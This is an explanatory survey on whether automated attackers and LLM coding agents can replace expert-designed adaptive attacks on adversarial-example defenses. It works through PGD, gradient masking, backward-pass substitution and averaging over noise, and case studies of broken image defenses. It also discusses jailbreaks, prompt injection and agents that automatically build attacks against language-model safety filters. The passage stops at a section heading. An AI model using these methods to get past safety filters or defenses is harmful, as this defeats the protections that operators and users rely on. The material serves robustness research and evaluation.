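# Whether automated attackers can replace insight-driven adaptive attacks on adversarial defenses

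## What is an adaptive attack, and why try to automate it?

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers described the problem in image classifiers in 2013. A network that sorts small photographs into ten categories may label 95% of them correctly and still label a cat as a truck after someone changes the pixel values too slightly for a viewer to notice. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), such changes can often reduce a classifier that beats people on ordinary images to random guessing.

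A defense is a model, training method, filter or added component meant to keep adversarial inputs from succeeding. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most image defenses into three families: training the model on adversarial examples, adding a second classifier that rejects suspicious images, and cleaning the image before the model classifies it. Teams have repeatedly published defenses with strong test results, and an expert has then read the code, worked out why the tests found so few adversarial examples, and designed an attack that finds them.

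An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker builds it after the defenders have completely specified the defense, and can attack again if they change anything afterwards. Recent work on language models also uses "adaptive" for any program that revises its attempts from one query to the next, even if it was designed without any knowledge of the defense. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on language-model agents, calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". The argument over automation concerns the defense-adaptive kind.

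Judging whether an attack succeeded requires a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In a common one for image classifiers, the attacker knows the network's full architecture and weights (the "white-box" setting), may change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Athalye and colleagues object to threat models that also limit the attacker's computing time, pointing out that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

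Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Testers can't try every alteration, so they run an attack and count how many inputs the model still gets right. If it gets 400 out of 1,000 images right, its robust accuracy is at most 40%, because a better attack might fool it on more of them.

### Following the gradient

Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, too many for trial and error to get far. Attackers use the gradient instead. For each number in the image, it gives how fast the loss, a score of how wrong the model's output is, would rise if that number went up slightly. An attack changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the network's weights to lower it.

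The most widely used method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give it as an update that the attacker repeats many times. With a limit on the change to each colour value, it reads:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $L(x_i, y)$ is the loss, and $\nabla_{x_i}$ is the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value in the image moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$ (or stays put if the slope is exactly zero). $B$ is the set of all images the threat model permits, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. The attack starts from a random point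 in $B$, and its updates aim to increase the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name.

A pixel value of 118 with a limit of 8 may end anywhere from 110 to 126. Suppose, for simplicity, that the attack starts at 118. With a step size of 2 and a slope that stays positive, the value goes to 120, 122, 124 and 126. The next step would take it to 128, but the projection returns it to 126. All 3,072 values move like this at once, and the program recomputes the slopes after every step. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

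### When the gradient disappears

A defense can stop this update without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification, in the hope of erasing small changes. The values 117.9, 118 and 118.1 all become 128. Because slight changes to the input leave the output unchanged, the slope of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the boundaries where the rounded value jumps. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ has the slope of $g$ as a factor by the chain rule, so it is zero away from those boundaries too. PGD then stays where it started however long it runs, and the tester records a robust accuracy close to the accuracy on clean images.

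But the attacker may still lower the pixel to 110, which rounds to 96. This changes what the classifier receives by 32, four times the nominal limit. Researchers call this gradient masking, where the defense hides or distorts the slopes that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples. It can also happen unintentionally. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantized networks, which round their numbers to save memory.

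The standard remedy depends on how software computes a gradient. A forward pass runs the image through the network and gets an output; a backward pass then works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying slopes as it goes. Athalye and colleagues left the forward pass alone, rounding included. On the backward pass they replaced the rounding with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The excuse for this is that rounding never moves a value very far, so $g(x) \approx x$. What comes out is the classifier's own gradient, taken at the rounded image $g(\hat{x})$:

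$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If this gradient indicates that a darker pixel would raise the loss, the attack lowers the value from 118 to 116, then 114, then 112, while the classifier still receives 128. At 110 it receives 96. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps than usual, but it has a direction again. The forward pass must keep the true rounding, though. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

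They called the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and the identity function is its simplest case. One defense, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. To approximate this encoding, they used a clipped ramp that gives the exact encoding when rounded down. The attack in the defense's original evaluation had reduced accuracy to 50%; the new attack reduced it to 0% under the same limit. A person had to examine the encoding to choose this ramp, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that the technique suits only functions that are already almost differentiable.

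Other defenses make random choices, such as resizing and padding the image differently on every run, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore follows the average gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using these remedies and one more for very deep computations, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The paper also lists symptoms of masking that a tester can check without understanding the defense: an attack that uses no gradients does better than one that does, a single large step beats many small ones, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can alter the input. Such checks are still useful. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defenses that compress an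 image and reconstruct it. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its true gradients but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients or none. Another held up, and attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly so, as they should be when a defense does little masking.

### Text instead of pixels

Language models face two related threats, jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get the model to act against its designer's intent, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to turn the system away from what the user wants, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read. According to the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted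 input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Testers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.

Attacks on language models have no natural counterpart to the image limit of "at most 8 steps per pixel", and *Position* (2025), a position paper on adversarial machine learning for language models, argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Gradients also help less, because text comes in discrete pieces and a small change of wording can shift the output in ways that gradients don't predict. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

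### Degrees of automation

Attacks are already partly automated, since PGD is a program. According to Nasr and colleagues, people find the best attacks in ordinary computer security, with software as an assistant, but for image classifiers an algorithm that needs little compute turned out to find adversarial examples far better than any person could. People still wrote the code and adjusted it to the defense. The open question is how much of that adjusting a program can take over.

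An attack suite automates the least of the attacker's work. It is a fixed set of attacks that runs the same way on every defense. The standard example for images is AutoAttack, which Tramèr and colleagues treated as the state of the art in 2020. A suite made up only of ordinary gradient attacks would find no slope in the rounding defense and pass it, but a suite that includes a gradient-free attack might break it. Variety helps only if the tester counts an image as lost when any attack in the suite succeeds on it, as Athalye and colleagues advise. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, robust accuracy is zero, even though neither attack alone gets it below 50%.

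A program can go further by searching over known attack parts. An attack consists of choices (which loss, what step size, how many restarts, what to do about a component without a useful slope), and the program can try combinations on the defense itself and keep the best. It would break the rounding defense if backward-pass substitution were among the parts it could try. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, includes a modest version as a baseline, in which Optuna, a standard tuning program, had 100 trials to find good settings for each of 25 published attacks.

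An attack agent is a language model with tools that writes attack code, runs it and revises it, so it isn't limited to such a list. In *Claudini*, the agent starts with a library of more than 30 earlier attacks and their scores. In each round it reads the results so far, proposes a variant, writes it in Python, runs it on a graphics processor and checks the results. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop for jailbreaks, in which a coding agent rewrites one program and the system keeps or reverts each edit according to the score. In both, the language model writes the program that produces the attacks rather than writing a persuasive prompt itself.

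Such an agent could write the identity substitution for the rounding defense, but it could also spend a hundred rounds adjusting step sizes, because the score shows only that an attack failed, not why. An agent that also diagnoses failures would notice that every gradient is zero, trace this to the rounding, and choose a suitable substitute. *AutoRISE* partly supports such diagnosis by returning each technique's success rate and the judges' reasons along with the score. *Claudini* acknowledges that its agents treat each complete attack run as one unit, whereas a human researcher would test half-formed ideas and inspect failures. In the preprint by Carlini and colleagues, agents that ran into misleading gradients never found the correct fix.

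### What "replace" could mean

An automated attacker might screen out weak defenses so that experts do not have to spend time on them. It might match the best break an expert would have found. Or its failure to break a defense might establish that the defense is safe. These goals place very different demands on the attacker, and people who argue about automation do not always say which one they mean.

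Thermometer encoding shows how much a tailored attack can reveal beyond a routine test. The paper that proposed the defense combined it with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy against its own gradient attack. It also tested the model on adversarial examples made on another model, which reduced accuracy to 67%. Any test suite could include this routine check, and it was enough to refute the 80% claim. The tailored attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%. A model with adversarial training and no encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made things worse, which nobody could have learned from the 67% result.

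The remaining 30% may not be real. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, so an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past the defense.

### The case for automating

The people who build a defense are usually the first to test it, and their record is poor. One of the nine defenses broken in 2018 resized images at random. Its developers considered an attack that covered many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging gradients, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

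Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defenses whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defenses they examined. Often the authors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without asking what the new one required. The problem persists for images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient attacks and concluded that the ones researchers normally choose risk giving overly optimistic results.

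Nasr and colleagues think testing is worse for language models than it was for images a decade earlier, because researchers test their defenses with a fixed list of old attack prompts or a generic attack on a small budget. They attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and their stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated benchmark for prompt injection, shows that some of these weaknesses can be found without a human. On one model, a purpose-built filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defenses held the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only one of them, Progent, did the same against adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports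 similar gaps in the testing of earlier defenses for web-browsing agents. One was hardened against adaptive text attacks, another was tested with a fixed instruction, and a third was evaluated without tailored attacks.

Outside experts could do better, but there are few of them and they have little reason to spend weeks on one defense. Nasr and colleagues regard human testers as the most effective source of tailored attacks, but note that they vary in skill and are expensive to use on a large scale. According to Carlini and colleagues, the field also does not usually see breaking a single defense as a "research contribution", so the published attack papers take on eight, nine, ten or thirteen at a time. A defense that is neither famous nor typical of some larger failure may never get a serious attacker. The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense,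 so little that nobody needs a publication to justify the attempt.

The same paper gives an idea of the backlog. Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 preprints covering ten years and used a simple classifier to pick out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model cut these to 1,652 candidate papers on defenses. After dropping papers without public code and checking the rest by hand, they had 211 confirmed defenses that differed meaningfully from one another. After spending a few hours trying to run each one, they could reproduce 46 papers.

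None of these figures is an exact count of untested defenses. The 1,652 includes false alarms because the filter was deliberately generous, and the 211 leaves out dozens of near-copies of adversarial training that one attack would probably handle together. Still, both are much larger than the number of published defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective, which the paper puts at just over thirty. The drop from 211 to 46 came mostly from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, so a good part of an attacker's work on old defenses is software repair, which an automated attacker would also have to do. The literature also keeps growing. A list at Waseda University, which a text classifier compiles, has 2,806 papers on adversarial examples, including both attacks and defenses, from mid-September 2025 to the start of September 2026.

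### "Cannot be automated"

Tramèr and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2020 paper that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. They had found no single strategy that would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They also conclude that no automated tool will be able to evaluate a defense comprehensively, "no matter how sophisticated". Their example is AutoAttack, a fixed suite. Language-model agents that could write and run attack code did not exist yet, so their claim about all automation rests on evidence from only one degree of it.

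*Claudini* takes the opposite view. It repeats the old rule that defenses must be tested against attacks tailored to them, and states that "autoresearch automates this principle". In autoresearch, an agent proposes, runs and revises attack code in a loop. The paper proposes that any new defense should, at a minimum, survive such an agent.

These positions are partly compatible. A minimum bar is a screening test, and screening can be useful even if no tool evaluates a defense comprehensively. The disagreement is over whether the agent produces a tailored attack at all, and the evidence in *Claudini* is mixed. Its most striking success, against a model trained to resist prompt injection, used methods that the agents had developed on other models for another task. By the 2018 definition, that is a very strong general attack, not an adaptive one. The run against an OpenAI safety filter better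 fits the claim that agents produce tailored attacks, because the agent developed its method on the model it was going to attack.

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two signers of the 2020 statement, later helped build the benchmark that tests it. The conference version of that work (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defenses, using models that are now more than a year old.

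## What does the human insight in a successful break consist of?

Papers that break defenses usually present the finished attack and leave out how anyone thought of it. The 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues is an exception. For each of thirteen defenses it sets out, in order, what the four researchers suspected after reading the original paper, what they tried, what failed and what finally worked. The job took two months, according to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*

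They considered only defenses accepted at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, so independent reviewers had already judged them interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defense they picked, so they didn't select cases to suit the results. But they did select for variety, so the thirteen probably differ from one another more than a random sample would.

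*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, using much the same method each time. They read each defense's paper for reasons its tests might have missed adversarial examples, then looked for more in the source code. From these they formed testable hypotheses, for instance that only one of a defense's four scoring terms mattered. Then they wrote an objective for the attack to maximize, chose a way to maximize it, and repeated the process using what they had learned from the last failure. They kept every attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defenses they broke confirmed the results, and the other team never replied.

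Six themes recur in these attacks. The paper marks which themes apply to which defense, and the totals are:

| Theme | Defenses, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, including any step that processes the input first | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter most and target those | 6 |
| Change the objective to make the attack simpler | 6 |
| Make sure that a higher value of the objective means a better attack | 5 |
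| Try different methods of optimizing the same objective | 5 |
| When training on adversarial examples, make them with a strong adaptive attack | 3 |

The last theme is advice to defenders, since a model trained against a weak attack won't resist a stronger one. No theme applies to more than seven defenses, and all but two defenses involve at least two themes.

### A defense without useful gradients

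A neural network applies a simple function, called the activation function, to the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed one that keeps the $k$ largest numbers in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer produces 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and $k$ is 2, the function keeps 5 and 3.01. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third number to 3.02, the function keeps that number and sets 3.01 to zero, so the next layer may receive quite different input. In a deep network these jumps are everywhere, and the gradient on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side.

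Xiao and colleagues used masking deliberately, although they knew that backward-pass substitution had beaten earlier masked defenses. They wrote that they knew of no smooth function that could serve as the substitute here, and that even if one existed, its errors would accumulate from layer to layer until the attack failed. On small colour photographs, with the usual limit of 8 steps of change per colour value, they reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training.

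Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these tests assumed an attack with access to gradients is always stronger than one without, even when the gradients are masked. They began with PGD anyway, but ran it for 400 steps instead of the 20 to 40 used in the original tests. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. So they plotted the loss along a line leading away from a clean image. It alternated between roughly flat stretches and jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the image.

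The plot explained the failure. The local gradient didn't reveal the overall slope the attack needed, just as each step of a staircase is level although the staircase rises. At each of 100 iterations, the researchers therefore averaged the local gradient over 20,000 random perturbations, typically about as large as the limit allowed. This required two million altered copies of each image, which takes a lot of computation but is within the threat model. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% and from 50.0% to 0.16%. The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so the new activation function had made the network less robust.

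The attackers saw that they did not need a smooth copy of the activation function, which Xiao and colleagues had thought impossible. Averaging the network's output over nearby inputs smooths the network as a whole, however its parts behave. Attackers were already using much the same method against defenses that make random choices.

### A detector that measures a lost lead

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) added a test for adversarial inputs to an unchanged classifier. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The test adds random noise to the image many times and measures how much the top class's lead over each other class shrinks. The lead barely changes on ordinary images, but on adversarial ones the noise partly cancels the attacker's changes, so the lead over the true class shrinks. The test caught 99% of the adversarial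 examples that PGD produced and flagged fewer than 1% of clean images.

Roth and colleagues also attacked their own test. Because the test relied on noise, they had PGD follow the gradient averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, a method that had earlier beaten a different randomized defense. The test still detected 71.4% of the adversarial images, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it.

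Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in these results. They made progress by rewriting the test's formula as a sum of two terms:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

Here $y$ is the class the model predicts, $i$ is some other class, $z$ gives the logits and $\delta$ is the noise. The term $s_2$ is the lead of class $y$ without noise, and $s_1$ is its average lead with noise, with the sign reversed. Their sum is therefore the lead that the noise takes away, and the test rejects the image if the sum is too large. With invented numbers and a threshold of 3, different images would compare like this:

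| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 | accept |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | reject |
| Attack making the smallest possible change | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | reject |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 34 | 6 | reject |

PGD makes the wrong class's lead as large as it can, so noise can reduce it a lot. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily pushes the image back across. Averaging over noise during the attack makes the lead more stable but leaves it abnormally large.

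This description of the problem more or less implies the solution, which is to aim for an ordinary lead. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image from another class and used PGD to bring the attacked image's logits as close as possible to the clean image's. The test now caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise. Roth and colleagues had already tried noise averaging, but with the wrong objective. When Tramèr and colleagues added it to the new objective, the test caught none of the attacks, and the classifier was wrong every time.

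Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. They first tried to improve the defense by training a small network to detect adversarial images from their logits with and without noise. Listing what a detector would use showed them what an attacker had to imitate. At one noise level, with 1% false alarms, the original test caught 96.1% of standard adversarial examples, 58.4% of those made with noise averaging and 0.0% of the imitations. They then trained a detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them with 5% false alarms. When they aimed the attack at that detector too, it caught only 1.7%.

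Two teams found the idea separately, which suggests that anyone who analyzed the test closely could have found it. Researchers had already published attacks in 2016 that alter an image so that a model's internal values match those of another image. The two teams contributed the insight that this technique applied here.

### An objective that rewards the wrong image

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function inconsistent when maximizing it perfectly can still fail to produce a successful attack. They found this fault in several of the original evaluations. It is easy to miss because the loss rises as expected, so the attack appears to be working.

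Suppose a detector gives each image a score and rejects anything above 1. The attacker maximizes the classification loss minus this score. Candidate A has a loss of 9 and a score of 2, for a total of 7. Candidate B has a loss of 3 and a score of 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The classifier mislabels both, but the detector rejects A and accepts B, so only B succeeds. The optimizer selects A because its total is higher. More steps, more restarts or a better search will only make it find A more reliably.

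The attacker might try giving the score more weight. If the objective is the loss minus $w$ times the score, B overtakes A once $w$ passes 4. At $w = 5$, A totals −1 and B totals 0.5. But there may also be a candidate C, which the classifier labels correctly, with a loss of 0.6 and a score of 0. Its total of 0.6 beats B's. B, the image that works, has the highest total only when $w$ is between 4 and 4.8, and the right range may be different for the next image. It is better to change the objective so that the attacker raises the classification loss until the classifier is wrong, then ignores the loss and only lowers the score. A and B have both passed the first stage, and B's total of −0.5 now beats A's −2. C hasn't passed it because the classifier still labels it correctly.

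Tramèr and colleagues found a real example in a defense they had expected to survive. The defense pairs an ordinary classifier with a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "truck", only the truck detector decides whether to reject it. The attack in the original evaluation first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, so it could be raising the ship detector's score while the classifier labeled the image "truck". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class in advance, pushed the classifier towards it, raised the score of that class's detector, and repeated this for every other wrong class. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

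An attack can still succeed with an inconsistent objective. Another defense took a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues first tried averaging the three networks' probabilities, to see how a simple attack did before building a better one. They knew this objective was inconsistent, because two votes are enough to win, but the attack cut accuracy to 1.5%.

### The one part that matters

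Some defenses have so many parts that the main difficulty is finding which part to attack. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) built a classifier that measures how well an image fits a model of each class. It uses three networks, random sampling, a score with four terms and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the four terms were unlikely to matter equally.

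Their first attempts failed, but trying a few thousand random changes brought accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. This was suspiciously easy, and they traced it to the classifier's own randomness, which made it mislabel the same unmodified digit 5% to 10% of the time. When they compared the four terms across classes, only the term for how well the label fits varied much. They attacked that term alone, averaging over more random samples than the defense used, and accuracy fell below 5% on both digits and photographs.

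Getting past the detector as well took more tries. Minimizing the detector's statistic was slow and didn't work. The attackers then noticed that, for photographs, the defense processed only features that an existing network had extracted from the image. If an attacked image has the same features as a clean image of another class, no later stage of the defense can distinguish them. An attack that matched features in this way succeeded every time, and the attackers admit they overlooked it at first.

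A defense by Verma and Swami allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. It trains many small classifiers that each output 0 or 1, and it assigns every class its own string of zeros and ones. The model picks the class whose string best matches the outputs, which is meant to keep one wrong output from changing the result. The original evaluation reported 57% accuracy on photographs with pixel changes of up to 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, and nearly 40% with changes of up to 0.5.

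The second figure caught the attackers' attention because it can't be right. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. The model has to give all these grey images the same label, which will be correct a tenth of the time if there are ten equally common classes. Any higher accuracy means that the attack used in the test was itself flawed. Verma and Swami, however, had taken the fall in accuracy at larger limits in the same graph as evidence that their defense wasn't masking gradients.

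Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, where the small classifiers' outputs went through a function that squeezes them between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, then another similar function, then a second logarithm. Computers handle such a chain badly, so the gradients were unreliable. They removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and switched to a loss that copes better with extreme values, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then brought it below 5% by trying each wrong class as a target, starting from five random points, and keeping any success along the way. The insight concerned a few lines of arithmetic at the end of the model and had little to do with the strings of zeros and ones on which the defense was based.

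### A mistake in the code

Four years later, the same impossible figure exposed another defense. The Sabre paper, published at IEEE S&P 2024, a major computer security conference, claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a limit of 0.5. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out a second impossible result. In one setting, Sabre scored 83% on clean images and 94% under attack. The Sabre paper attributed the increase to the defense removing noise. But an attacker can leave the image unchanged, which by these figures would have been a stronger attack than the ones in the evaluation.

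*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the masked gradients to an error in the evaluation code. The code applied backward-pass substitution, which is meant for steps without a useful gradient, to a transformation that already had one, and the substitute masked it. Carlini removed the substitution by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Sabre replied that its released code was incomplete, and provided a new version with a rounding step that the paper had never described. Rounding does need backward-pass substitution, but this time the evaluation left it out. Carlini added it, which again took one line, and broke the new version. A third version changed about 300 lines, and he broke it by disabling one of them. He had to add a standard technique to break one version and remove it to break another, so he needed to know which fault each version had. Carlini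 calls the attack "entirely uninteresting" and thinks that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break defenses like this one.

Suspicious numbers led Tramèr and colleagues to a coding problem in 2020 too. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, where they would expect a gap of a few percentage points. The code left the sign function out of the PGD update. Without it, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident, so the attack barely changed the image. The defense also used this version of PGD in its detector to estimate how far an image lay from the border between classes. The paper never defined PGD, so reading it wouldn't have revealed any of this.

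### Does this show that the work cannot be automated?

The first argument against automation is that Tramèr and colleagues needed a variety of attacks, and no single one would have beaten all thirteen defenses. AutoAttack had already targeted four of the same defenses, but it only partly broke two that they broke completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues support their argument with an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, as rounding stops plain PGD.

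The thirteen defenses were chosen to avoid repeats, which explains some of the variety in the attacks. It would be surprising if a single attack worked on all of them. Published defenses in general are less varied, because many are near-copies of one another.

They also say that the tools for all thirteen breaks already existed, and that the trouble with the original evaluations was "methodological rather than technical". Carlini had hoped to find defenses failing in some new and interesting way, and was disappointed to find them failing "in just the same way as before". If so, a good part of the insight lay in choosing among known techniques.

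Some breaks required little insight. A conference reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues remarked that adjusting PGD's settings had been enough for many of the defenses, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a careful adaptive attack. The best example is a defense that combines several networks and trains them to differ in how they rank the wrong classes. A program that knew nothing about this defense could have tried every step used to break it. The defense's own evaluation reported 48.4% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of PGD's steps, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then switched to another published attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

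Suppose, though, that every defense did need an attack of its own. It still wouldn't follow that the work needs a person. No single key opens every door in a building, but a caretaker with the full ring can open them all by trying one after another. Write $W(s,d)$ for "strategy $s$ breaks defense $d$", and let $p$ be a procedure that examines a defense and returns a strategy, $p(d)$. Then

$$\neg\exists s\,\forall d\; W(s,d) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \neg\exists p\,\forall d\; W(p(d),d)$$

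The thirteen breaks support the claim that no single strategy works on every defense. They can't establish that no procedure can pick a working strategy for every defense, which is what "cannot be automated" would require. A program that ran all thirteen attacks in turn, each set up for its own defense, would break all thirteen defenses, but it wouldn't show that the human insight had been automated, because people wrote those attacks after studying those defenses. A better test is a fourteenth defense, where the questions are whether some combination of known moves breaks it and whether a program can find that combination, by search or with a language model that reads the code.

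The informal rule doesn't settle whether a program can replace a human expert, because it applies to both. A procedure for choosing attacks is itself a kind of attack, so someone could presumably build a weak defense that it fails to break, but the same is true of any particular expert with two months to work. The rule is a reason to distrust any attacker's failure as evidence that a defense is strong.

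Some of the choosing is already explicit enough to program. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) categorized the ways gradient attacks fail and devised six measurements that detect these failures automatically, along with a protocol for applying the matching fixes. They tested these on more than 15 models in three domains and describe the result as a first step. A program could also check for accuracy that is impossible at a given limit. That check would have flagged both Sabre and the defense by Verma and Swami, but the program would still have had to find the faulty line of code.

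An attacker might also do without the insight by querying the model repeatedly and using only its answers. One of the 2020 reviewers asked why Tramèr and colleagues hadn't done that to all thirteen defenses. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the question of whether an attacker who doesn't know what a detector measures could still get past it by querying, and *The Odds are Odd* would be a good test. But such attacks do badly against defenses that make random choices, as Tramèr and colleagues note, so they can't always replace understanding.

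The attack on the defense with the missing sign function is the best candidate for real invention among the thirteen. The defense's detector rejects an image if noise changes the model's output too much, or if PGD needs too many steps to push the image across a decision boundary. An adversarial example must therefore be stable under noise yet close to a boundary, and the defense relies on no such image existing. The original evaluation used a four-term loss to try to meet all the requirements at once. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a very confident adversarial example, then used binary search along the straight line between it and the original image to find a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. They describe this as a new type of adaptive attack, and it came from thinking about which images could pass both checks.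 Even so, a standard technique, matching the features of a clean image, might have worked as well. They chose the special-purpose attack partly to show the variety of possible attacks, and left testing the standard one as an exercise for the reader.

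## How far does a search over known attack parts get?

If most breaks combine known techniques, a program might find the right combination by trying many of them on the defense. Such a program would have to beat AutoAttack, the fixed suite of attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They blamed many poor evaluations on ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

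Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and return to the best image found so far. One version keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of gaps between logits, which stays the same if a defense multiplies all its logits by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, keeping those that help. The defense fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

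AutoAttack needs no adjustment for a new defense. On 49 classifiers without random components, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop was larger than ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

AutoAttack adjusts its step size as it runs, but it has no way to change strategy based on its results. On a network with the k-winners-take-all activation function, which is designed to scramble gradients, FAB, one of its four attacks, failed on every image the network had classified correctly. Square Attack alone cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%, and all four together cut it to 18.50%. A person who saw those results would have stopped using local gradients and put more effort into sampling.

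### Writing expert attacks as parts

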